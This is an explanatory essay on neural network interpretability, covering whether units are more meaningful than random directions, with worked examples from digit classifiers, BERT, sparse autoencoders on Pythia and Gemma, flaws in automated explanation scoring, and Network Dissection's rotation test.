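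In a space of word vectors, directions carry meaning. For example, the direction from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen". Szegedy and colleagues note that word vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. They consider this conclusion similar to their own but even stronger.

We can see why rotation does no harm by giving the four words made-up vectors with two coordinates and rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as before.

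| Word | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| woman | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| king | (4, 0) | (2.83, −2.83) |
| queen | (4, 2) | (4.24, −1.41) |

In the original vectors, the first coordinate measures royalty and the second measures gender. The sum king − man + woman is (4 − 1 + 1, 0 − 0 + 2), or (4, 2), which is "queen". With the rotated vectors, the same sum gives (4.24, −1.41), which is "queen" again. But neither coordinate now measures gender alone, because going from "man" to "woman" raises both of them by 1.41. For any rotation Q and any vectors k, m and w,

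Qk − Qm + Qw = Q(k − m + w),

so the arithmetic works equally well in every set of axes. A successful analogy therefore gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates to rotated ones.

The word arithmetic is good evidence that directions other than the coordinate axes can be meaningful. It is weaker evidence for the digit experiment's claim that nearly any direction is meaningful, because the direction from "man" to "woman" isn't random. You find it by subtracting one known word from another. A random direction in the table above would mix royalty and gender in some arbitrary proportion.

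*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) later took the first of these positions for image networks. It reserves the word "feature" for interpretable directions and accepts that single units may not be among them. It uses algorithms to search for more interpretable directions, which would be pointless if every random direction were equally interpretable.

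Image classifiers also differ from word vectors because they apply a sigmoid or ReLU to each hidden unit separately. This makes their computation depend on the unit axes, whereas adding and subtracting word vectors doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Missing controls

Szegedy and colleagues do not report how many units and random directions they inspected, or how they chose the rows they printed. They could have taken the first four of each or picked the clearest four out of hundreds. Under their pictures of adversarial examples for AlexNet, in the same paper, they state that they chose the examples strictly at random, with no selection afterwards, but they say nothing similar about the rows for units and random directions.

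Four rows would be a small sample even if chosen at random. If only half of all random directions gave readable rows, four chosen at random would still all be readable one time in 16. If the rows were picked for clarity, the figures show that readable random directions exist, but not how common they are.

They also don't report who wrote the captions, or whether that person knew which rows came from units. A rater who saw the rows shuffled and unlabeled could have described each one and rated its clarity. Without this check, a caption might reflect what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who expected units to be special might look harder for a pattern in their rows, while someone who expected the opposite might find patterns too readily in the rows from random directions.

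Shalizi's more basic objection, to both the original claim about units and the critique of it, is that people are very good at finding something in common among unrelated things. He cited an experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009) in which people given random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". He then asked how much meaning people would find in the same number of randomly chosen images as in a unit's row. Szegedy and colleagues include no such random rows, so we can't tell how much of the apparent meaning comes from the network and how much from the person looking at the images.

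An untrained network would have been another useful control. If random directions in a network with random weights also gave rows of similar strokes, readable rows would be weak evidence of what training had achieved. This is a real possibility, because the untrained ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2024 scored above chance on photographs. It is even more likely with digits, because digit images that lie close together tend to look alike.

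Finally, the experiment has no score. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* proposes one that would suit it. Take the M images that score highest along a direction v, measure how similar each pair of them is, and average over all the pairs:

II(v) = (2 / M(M − 1)) × the sum of sim(xₐ, x_b) over all pairs a < b.

II stands for "interpretability index", and sim measures the similarity between two images. A row of ten images has 45 pairs. The formula treats a unit like any other direction, so you could use it to make the comparison that the 2013 paper makes by eye. You would compute the index for every unit in the layer, for a few thousand random directions, and for a few thousand random sets of M test digits, then repeat this in an untrained copy of the network. If the units were special in this respect, they would tend to score higher than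 the random directions. If people were only imagining the patterns, the units and the random directions would both score about the same as the random sets.

The index would score a row of ten nearly identical 1s higher than a row of ten different digits that all had a loop at the bottom, even though the second row is better evidence of a loop detector. Its scores would also depend on whether sim compared raw pixels or something closer to what people see.

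Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience for Shalizi's talk, suggested that the images for the units might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions, even if both kinds of row were easy to describe. For example, a unit's top 6s might be ordinary and well formed, while a random direction's might be odd ones that happened to share a slant. Comparing captions would not reveal this difference.

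The digit experiment doesn't seem to have a well-known replication with these controls. Later researchers have mostly tested the claim on networks trained on photographs. By 2017 the claim was accepted enough that *Network Dissection*, which matched units with labelled visual concepts, treated it as the default assumption, but the paper's test with random rotations of an AlexNet layer gave evidence against it.

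## Why a random direction can look meaningful

People who interpret a unit by its top-activating images usually assume that the unit encodes whatever property those images share. The digit experiment casts doubt on this, because the top images for random directions were as easy to interpret as those for units. Either nearly every direction in the layer encodes a stroke, or a direction's top images can share a property that the direction does not encode. A made-up layer shows that the second explanation is possible.

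### Ten clusters and a random direction

As a made-up example, suppose a layer has 100 units and groups images of handwritten digits into ten clusters, one per digit. Each digit has 1,000 images and a mean vector of length 10, and the ten mean vectors are at right angles to one another. The activations for an image are its digit's mean vector plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. Two images of the same digit are typically about 7 apart, and two images of different digits about 16 apart.

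Now draw a random direction v of length 1. An image of digit k, with mean vector μₖ and noise z, gets the score

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = ⟨μₖ, v⟩ + ⟨z, v⟩.

The term ⟨μₖ, v⟩ is the same for every image of digit k. In 100 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of typical size 1/√100, or 0.1, along any fixed direction. Since μₖ has length 10, the average scores of the ten digits vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Within each digit, noise makes the scores vary around that digit's average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

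Nobody chose v to suit a particular digit, but one of the ten digits must have the highest average along it. Among ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest is 1.54 on average and the second largest is 1.00. Suppose the 6s average 1.54 along v and the 0s average 1.00.

With these values, an image needs a score of about 2.71 to be among the top ten of the 10,000. That score is 2.34 standard deviations above the average for 6s, and between nine and ten of the 1,000 images of 6 reach it. It is 3.42 standard deviations above the average for 0s, and only about 0.3 of the 1,000 images of 0 are expected to reach it. Almost no images of other digits do. So nine or ten of the top ten images are 6s, and anyone looking at the row would see a clear lower round stroke.

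Yet v is almost perpendicular to the mean vector of the 6s, at an angle of about 81 degrees, and it is a poor detector of 6s. Of the roughly 690 images that score above 1.54, about 190 show other digits, mostly 0s. The average 6 scores only about one standard deviation of noise higher than the average 0, but in the far tail, where the top ten images all lie, 6s outnumber 0s by about 30 to 1.

Other draws of v would give less uniform rows. If the 6s and the 0s were only 0.1 apart along v, the row would contain about six 6s and four 0s, and its caption might have to name both digits. More noise also makes the row less uniform, but surprisingly slowly. With four times as much noise, two images of the same digit would be about 28 apart and two of different digits about 32. The clusters would hardly be visible, but about five of the top ten images would still be 6s.

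A unit direction eᵢ would behave like a random direction if the clusters lay at no special angle to the unit axes. Units and random directions would then give readable rows equally often, as Szegedy and colleagues reported. Any layer that groups similar images together without regard to its axes should produce this result, so it doesn't show that every direction encodes something. We don't know whether the layer in the digit experiment was like this, but a layer near the end of a classifier probably forms such groups, since the output has to separate the ten digits.

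### A single pixel passes the test

Readable rows don't require a network. Suppose the image itself is the feature space, so that φ(x) = x and each of the 784 coordinates is the brightness of one pixel. If we sort the MNIST test images by a single pixel, every image at the top has ink at that point, so a stroke passes through the same place in all of them. Sorting by a pixel in the middle of the frame would rank 1s, 3s and 8s highly and leave out most 0s, and "stroke through the middle" would be a fair caption. Many images would tie for first place because pixel values have a maximum, but the caption would fit any ten of them.

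The usual assumption is correct here, since the pixel measures what the caption describes. It does so without any training, because the digits in MNIST are aligned. So if the units of a trained network give rows like these, the rows alone are not evidence that training produced stroke detectors.

Along a random direction in pixel space, digits with a lot of ink tend to appear at both ends of the ranking, because doubling the brightness of an image doubles its score, whether that score is positive or negative. A row of these thick, bold digits would look fairly uniform from their thickness alone, regardless of the shapes of their strokes.

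### One unit, four collections of text

We can check what a direction encodes by keeping the direction and changing the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studies a language model from 2018. They used BERT's last layer, which represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

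They took the ten sentences that scored highest on a unit or a random direction within one collection. They also made sets of ten random sentences, the control that Shalizi had found missing from the digit experiment. Two people examined each set and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
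|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

People found patterns about as often for random directions as for units, although with so few sets, a true gap of nearly 20 points either way would also fit the results. They found patterns far less often in sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining them. Still, at least one of the two people saw a pattern in about half of the sets of random sentences, which supports Shalizi's worry that people find themes too easily. The standard was also lenient, since a pattern needed to cover only three of the ten sentences. On average, a pattern covered about seven sentences in the sets for units and random directions, and five in the sets of random sentences.

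The patterns changed when the researchers used another collection. On the Quora questions, the top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and were about historical events. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any one of these lists would have seemed enough to label the unit. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

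Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three ways in which a space can contain a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Wherever you start, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with that concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the part of the space where the sentences of one dataset lie.
- A local concept has no such direction. Sentences about mathematics, for example, may lie close together without any direction along which mathematics becomes steadily more common.

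A local concept can fill the top of a ranking, as the 6s did. Its sentences lie close together, so if one has a very high score, its neighbours probably do too. The researchers found that each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The top-ranked sentences in each collection therefore come from a different neighbourhood with its own theme.

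To test this explanation, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. If a pattern comes from a tight neighbourhood, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where people had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap is small in both groups, so tight neighbourhoods may only partly explain the patterns.

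A few unusual sentences were also top sentences for many units. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 units. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others took 48% of the top places, much as heavy digits would often appear at the ends of a ranking in pixel space. But the patterns still changed between collections after the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so outliers weren't the main cause.

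Some units followed a concept beyond their top sentences. The researchers sorted the sentences of each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance this would happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four at once, where chance would produce almost none. So some concepts are global, but most of these trends hold only for particular kinds of text. The researchers report this analysis only for units, so it doesn't show whether random directions would have had as many such trends.

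### Untrained language models

Researchers now study far more directions than people could label by hand. Many come from sparse autoencoders, and researchers usually call them features. To label a feature, they have a language model read the text that activates it most and write an explanation. A model then uses that explanation to predict where the feature is active in other text. EleutherAI, which publishes a widely used tool for this, reports that explanations written by language models are similar to those written by people. It estimates that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs $1,300 when a cheap model writes the explanations, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

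Like the earlier tests with people and photographs, this one requires correct predictions about new cases. If it works for features that a network has learned, it should give low scores to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of several randomised versions of it. One version was the model before any training. In the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, and either replaced the model's embeddings too or kept them. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model starts from for each token (a word or piece of a word).

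The experiment also included a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The researchers scored 100 features from each sparse autoencoder by showing a language model text with some tokens marked and asking it to judge whether the marked tokens fitted the feature's explanation.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations followed a similar pattern.

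The control suggests why random weights can score so well. In a randomised model, the word "trainers" starts from the same embedding every time, so its activations are likely to cluster even though the layers above are untrained. A sparse autoencoder can find that cluster and give it a feature. Heap and colleagues' examples from randomised models include features for "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". A feature for a single word is easy to explain, and the explanation predicts its activations well. When every token gets fresh noise instead, the clusters and the high scores disappear.

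Defenders of sparse autoencoders made this point soon after the first version of the study appeared. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* argues that single-token features are the easiest kind to score, since "activates on this token" explains them completely. The thread also quotes an account of a control experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 on a small model with random weights. Its researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

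Heap and colleagues largely agree, and their own data support the defenders. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in the randomised ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still got high scores. So sparse autoencoders find something in trained models that they don't find in random ones. But the average score didn't reveal this difference, so the evidence supports the features more than the score.

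A network also may not use a feature, even if words describe it well, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, the feature for "trainers" in a randomised Pythia model can't be helping the model to predict text, because the model can't predict text at all.

### Random directions inside the sparse autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder has an input direction for each feature, which determines when the feature is active, and an output direction, which it uses to rebuild the layer's activations. The researchers trained a standard sparse autoencoder with 73,728 features on a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared it with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random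 output directions. The second could adjust its output directions only slightly, keeping each one's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third had fixed random input directions.

They scored each version on how much of the variation in the activations it could rebuild. They also tested how well a single feature could identify a concept, such as the language of a text, with 0.5 as the score for guessing. In a third test, they changed feature values to try to edit one fact without changing others, for example changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French.

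| Version of the sparse autoencoder | Variation rebuilt | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random output directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random input directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The automated interpretability score measures how often a language model could tell from an explanation whether a text activated a feature. In a test of 200 features from each version, the main result was 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for full training.

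The headline figures overstate how well any single restricted version performs overall, because they use the best restricted version for each test. The 0.69 for identifying concepts and the 0.73 for editing facts come from different versions. Across several layers and models, full training was significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30.

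The version with fixed random input directions is the closest to the digit experiment, because a random direction determines which texts activate each feature. It did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The test included texts that activated a feature weakly as well as strongly, so a clear theme among the top texts was not enough for a high score. A high score is less surprising when the output directions are random but the input directions are learned. Training can then still determine when each feature is active, and the interpretability score measures only that.

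Keeping the output directions near their starting points also leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31. Performance fell only a little further, to 0.64 for identifying concepts and 0.68 for editing facts, so the room for learning at 0.8 can't explain all of the result.

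Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method, and that seems right. A score of 0.87 doesn't show that training found the right directions, since a version that could barely move half of its directions scored about as high. But their results don't show that random directions are as easy to explain as learned ones, and the results for the version with random input directions suggest that they aren't.

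The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably more than measurement noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automated interpretability test five times on one sparse autoencoder and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculated that a difference above 0.016 between two single runs is reliable. That threshold accounts for noise from repeating the test, but not from retraining the sparse autoencoder. The score did not clearly distinguish similar sparse autoencoders. He also could not test whether it measures the right thing by checking it against known features, because his artificial data had no text for a language model to explain.

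### Scoring without reading the explanation

A scorer could also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at how researchers build the test items. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their explanations, stores marked-token tests for GPT-2 like the one Heap and colleagues used. The passages are 17 tokens long. In a random sample of 500 features, the feature was most active on the middle token in 91.3% of the active passages.

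So it is possible to answer without the explanation by saying yes whenever the middle token has a mark. Chen calculates that this rule gets 97.9% right, averaging its accuracy on active and inactive passages, while the language models that read the explanations got 83.8%. Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If those on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would get 88.0%, and its lead over the models would no longer be statistically clear. Another rule, which only counts the marks, gets 96.9% wherever they are placed.

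An older benchmark from OpenAI has a similar flaw. A model uses an explanation of a unit to predict the unit's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. GPT-4's predictions average 0.160. The files list the five passages that activate the unit most first, and a rule that predicts activity only on the first five passages scores 0.227. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it couldn't exploit it. But a score of 0.160 is hard to take as evidence of a good explanation when a rule that uses neither the text nor the explanation scores higher.

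It is less clear whether the language models on Neuronpedia used the shortcuts available to them. Chen found 11 active passages per scorer in which the middle token had no mark, so the rule would wrongly reject them. The three scorers he checked correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of these passages. This is some evidence that they were not following the rule, but the cases are very few.

He also tested whether the shortcut changes which features look best. He scored 49 features on the stored passages and on new ones, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. For 44 of the features, scores were lower on the new passages, although the new passages were also longer and differed in other ways. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, so features that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other. The test did not show that the shortcut distorts the ranking, but it used only one scorer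 and too few features to rule this out.

The new passages are the best evidence for automated scoring. With the correct explanations, the scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations. When Chen gave it explanations for other features, the correlation fell to 0.013. With a smaller open model as the scorer, it fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about when features are active. Chen recommends publishing every interpretability score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, so that readers can see how much the explanation adds.

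## Testing the unit axes by rotating them

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a language model looked at a unit's top examples and decided what they had in common. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues instead fixed a list of visual concepts in advance and scored every unit in a layer against every concept. They then rotated the layer's axes and repeated the scoring.

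### Scoring units against labelled pixels

The list comes from Broden, a collection of photographs the researchers assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, each corresponding to an English word. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "black", "cat" and "leg".

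A unit in a convolutional layer has one activation for each position in the image, so its output for a photograph is a coarse map. The method treats this map as an attempt to outline a concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record unit k's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels where it reaches Tₖ. The marked area for image x is Mₖ(x).
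4. Compare Mₖ(x) with L_c(x), the pixels labelled with concept c, and repeat this for every concept.

The score for unit k and concept c is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images. If a unit marks 200 pixels, lamps cover 300, and the two areas share 100, the union has 400 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. A unit loses points both for marking things that aren't lamps and for missing lamps. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as c, because an image without any object labels can't show whether a unit finds lamps.

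A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it counts only for the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is the number of distinct concepts its units detect, so ten lamp detectors add one to the score.

A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low, but how low it really is depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit's marked area covers 0.5% of the pixels that count towards the score. If a share p of that area lies on a concept that covers a share c of the pixels, then

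IoU = 0.005p / (0.005 + c − 0.005p),

and setting this equal to 0.04 gives the smallest p that is enough for a match.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the marked area on the concept by chance | Share needed for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |

A unit can pass for a rare concept even if most of what it marks is something else, but it has to be nearly perfect to pass for a common one. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, no unit can pass. Colours can be this common, since every pixel has one. If more than an eighth of all pixels were black, even a perfect detector of black would fail. By comparison, the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), describes units for buses and aeroplanes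 with an IoU above 0.25 as particularly good.

### Do people agree with the labels?

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People had already written short descriptions of the network's units after looking at the patches of photographs that activated each unit most. Raters accepted these descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth and last convolutional layer, so the researchers treated those 194 as interpretable.

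Raters then saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the human description or the automatic label from Broden, and the raters didn't know which. In the fifth layer, they approved the human descriptions 91% of the time and the automatic labels 71% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that approval of the automatic labels varied by type, with 86% for scenes, 75% for objects and parts, and 39% for textures.

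The automatic labels fitted worse in lower layers. In the first layer, raters approved 37% of them, compared with 82% of the human descriptions. Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that units in lower layers respond to, so the method probably misses many units that a person could describe.

The 71% is decent support for the labels that the method gives to fifth-layer units. But the raters saw only the most active regions, which are the easiest part of a unit's behaviour to describe. They also never judged random mixtures of units, so we can't tell from this check whether the method misses random directions that people would have found just as readable.

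### The rotation

The main test used the same layer, from an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For an image x, the layer's output f(x) has 256 numbers at each position in the image, one from each unit. The researchers drew an orthogonal matrix Q at random, with every rotation of the 256 axes equally likely. Each coordinate of Qf(x) is a random mixture of the 256 units, and the researchers scored each mixture as if it were a unit.

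If most directions in the layer point to some concept, rotating the axes should replace one set of matched concepts with another of about the same size. If training instead lined concepts up with units, the rotation should break many of the matches. After the rotation, the number of distinct matched concepts fell by 80%.

The test also included partial rotations, written Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions combines turns in separate planes, and Q^α makes each turn by a fraction α of its full angle. For a typical random Q, each new axis has a cosine of about 0.90 with its old unit when α is 0.25, about 0.64 when α is 0.5, and about 0.30 when α is 0.75. At α = 1, each new axis is almost perpendicular to its old unit. The number of concepts declined as α increased, as you would expect if the matches depended on how close the axes were to the units.

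Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts dropped in both, so one unlucky draw of Q doesn't explain the result either. The drop was larger in the network trained on scenes, which had more matched concepts before the rotation.

The rotation takes nothing away from the layer. Let g be the rest of the network, which turns f(x) into an answer, and write r = Qf(x) for the rotated output. Now define a new upper part, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation first. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

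g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The new network gives the same answer as the old one for every image. When the next step is a weighted sum of all the inputs, the new network needs no extra operation, because WQᵀ can replace the weights W.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether rotating a layer makes it harder to learn from. They froze the lower part of an AlexNet and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. The original network recognised 50.3% of scenes correctly. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% with the normal axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. Rotating the axes greatly reduced the number of matched concepts but hardly changed accuracy, so we can't infer from a network's accuracy that its units are interpretable.

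The study also followed the scene network through training, which helps supply a control that the digit experiment lacked. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, and training from three other random starting points gave similar numbers of concepts. The network therefore seems to learn the matches for objects and parts, whereas the top images for a single MNIST pixel all share a stroke without any training.

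### What the count leaves out

The number of matched concepts fell by 80%, which does not mean that the directions became 80% less interpretable. This figure might exaggerate the difference for three reasons.

The list of labels may suit units better than mixtures. It contains single English words, and the researchers merged labels that differed only in position, such as "left" and "top". Most of the captions from 2013 would have no match on it. It has no label for "upper round stroke", and a direction for white dogs would be scored against "white" and "dog" separately and might match neither well enough to count. In the invented layer with two loop detectors, each unit had a simple description, but the mixture needed a compound one ("loops at both ends"). If this is typical, random directions could be readable and still fail to match a label more often than units do.

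*Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit scores badly if its concept isn't in Broden. Missing concepts could explain part of why random mixtures score so much worse than units, but only if they affect mixtures more than units. Even then, I think most people would accept that units have a special status if they matched simple words much more often than random mixtures did. The missing concepts limit what the result shows about readable directions in general, but it still counts against the claim that units are no different from random mixtures.

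The cut-off can also exaggerate the effect of a rotation. If the units all scored 0.05 and the mixtures all scored 0.035, the scores would have fallen by 30%, but the number of detectors would have fallen by 100%. The researchers write that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This supports their comparisons between networks, but the size of the drop after a rotation could still be quite different with a cut-off of 0.03 or 0.06.

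The raw scores are more useful here. For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best random mixture. The units had the higher IoU for most of them, and their top patches also looked like better matches. But for heads, the mixture's top patches looked highly consistent, and its weakness showed only in its IoU, which is measured over the whole dataset.

Finally, the method counts each concept once. If 100 random mixtures all responded to grass, they would add only one concept, even though all were readable. The number of distinct concepts could therefore fall by 80% while the number of readable directions fell by much less. The researchers prefer distinct concepts because they want to measure how varied a layer's detectors are, which is reasonable when choosing axes to inspect. Counting readable directions would be a better way to find out how often a random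 direction is readable.

Counting distinct concepts also makes it harder to compare layers of different sizes. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the fifth layer to 768 units, they found many more concepts, but expanding it to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. By this count, ResNet ranked first of five designs and GoogLeNet fourth, though GoogLeNet had the highest average in the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The rotation test avoids the problem of layer size because the layer has 256 axes both before and after rotation.

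The difference remains despite these objections, but they make it hard to infer from "80% fewer concepts" how much more often a unit is interpretable than a random direction.

### Why the 2013 result looked different

The rotation test contradicts the 2013 abstract's claim of "no distinction" between units and random mixtures, at least for the layers tested. It doesn't contradict the rows of images, because the two studies measured different things.

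| | Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | *Network Dissection* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Any shared property that a person can describe | A concept on a fixed list, with an IoU above 0.04 |
| Images that matter | The few with the highest scores | The top 0.5% of positions, plus the labelled areas that the unit misses |
| What the result reports | Rows for four units and four random directions in each network | The number of concepts matched by all 256 units, and by 256 random mixtures |
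| Networks | One trained on digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet | An AlexNet trained on scenes |

After an 80% drop, the random mixtures still match a fifth as many concepts as the units do. If the units matched, say, 50 concepts, the mixtures would match 10. At least 10 of the 256 mixtures would then pass, which is more than enough to fill four convincing rows.

The mixture for heads links the two studies even more closely. Someone looking only at its top patches, as in the 2013 study, would conclude that it detected heads about as well as a unit does. A few top examples don't show the difference very well, which may also explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues found units and random directions about equally interpretable in BERT.

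It would be too quick to put everything down to the method, though. Consider the made-up layer of digits again, with ten clusters of 1,000 images, where the 6s scored highest along a random direction and the 0s came second. Counting images instead of pixels, the top 0.5% would be 50 images, about 47 of them 6s. The IoU with the concept "6" would be

47 / (50 + 1,000 − 47) ≈ 0.047.

A perfect detector of 6s would get 50/1,000, or 0.05, so the random direction does nearly as well and passes the cut-off. With 100 random directions, each of the ten digits would almost certainly come first along several of them, and all ten would probably be matched. Rotating the axes would then not change the count, even if ten of the original units had been perfect digit detectors.

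On simple data with a few tight clusters, even the stricter method could fail to tell special axes from arbitrary ones. When hundreds of concepts appear together in the same photographs, a random mixture of units can blend many more of them. The digit result and the scene result could therefore both be correct for their own networks. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the data, researchers would need to do a count on a digit network, with labels for strokes as well as whole digits.

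The layer may also matter. The 2013 claim is about the last feature layer, while the rotation test used AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has fully connected layers above it.

Olah and colleagues found in *Feature Visualization* that random directions are often interpretable, but less often than units. This finding falls between the two results and seems to me the most natural way to fit the evidence together. Some random directions are interpretable, as the 2013 rows suggest, but units match concepts considerably more often in the layers that Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested.

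### Comparing axes without a list of concepts

Any list of concepts reflects what people have words for. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing networks with one another in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract for work that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in full in 2026. If the axes are arbitrary, a unit in one network should have no particular counterpart in a separately trained network; otherwise, similar units should recur across networks.

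De Varda and colleagues set out the matching score that Khosla's group introduced. Take two systems, X and Y, and show them the same stimuli, such as photographs or sounds. Let Xᵢ be the list of responses of unit i in X, and Yⱼ the responses of unit j in Y. On one part of the stimuli, find the best partner in X for each unit of Y:

m(j) = arg max |corr(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)|, over all units i of X.

Then measure the correlation of each pair on the remaining stimuli, and average over the n units of Y:

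score = (1/n) × the sum over j of sⱼ corr(X_m(j), Yⱼ),

where sⱼ is 1 or −1, the sign of the correlation in the first part. A unit that reliably goes down when its partner goes up is therefore still a good match. Using new stimuli for the second step matters because, with hundreds of candidates, some unit will always appear to match by luck.

Rotating X can lower the score even though it doesn't change the distances between images. For example, two networks might each have one unit for loops at the top of a digit and another for loops at the bottom, with the two kinds of loop varying independently and by the same amount. Each unit correlates perfectly with one in the other network, so the score is 1. Rotating one network by 45 degrees makes each of its axes an equal mixture of the two kinds of loop. Each axis then has a correlation of size 1/√2 with either unit in the other network, so the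 score drops to 0.71.

Rotation lowers the score more in large layers. With 256 independent units instead of two, a full random rotation would lower it from 1 to about 0.19. If the axes were already arbitrary, another rotation would not change the score on average.

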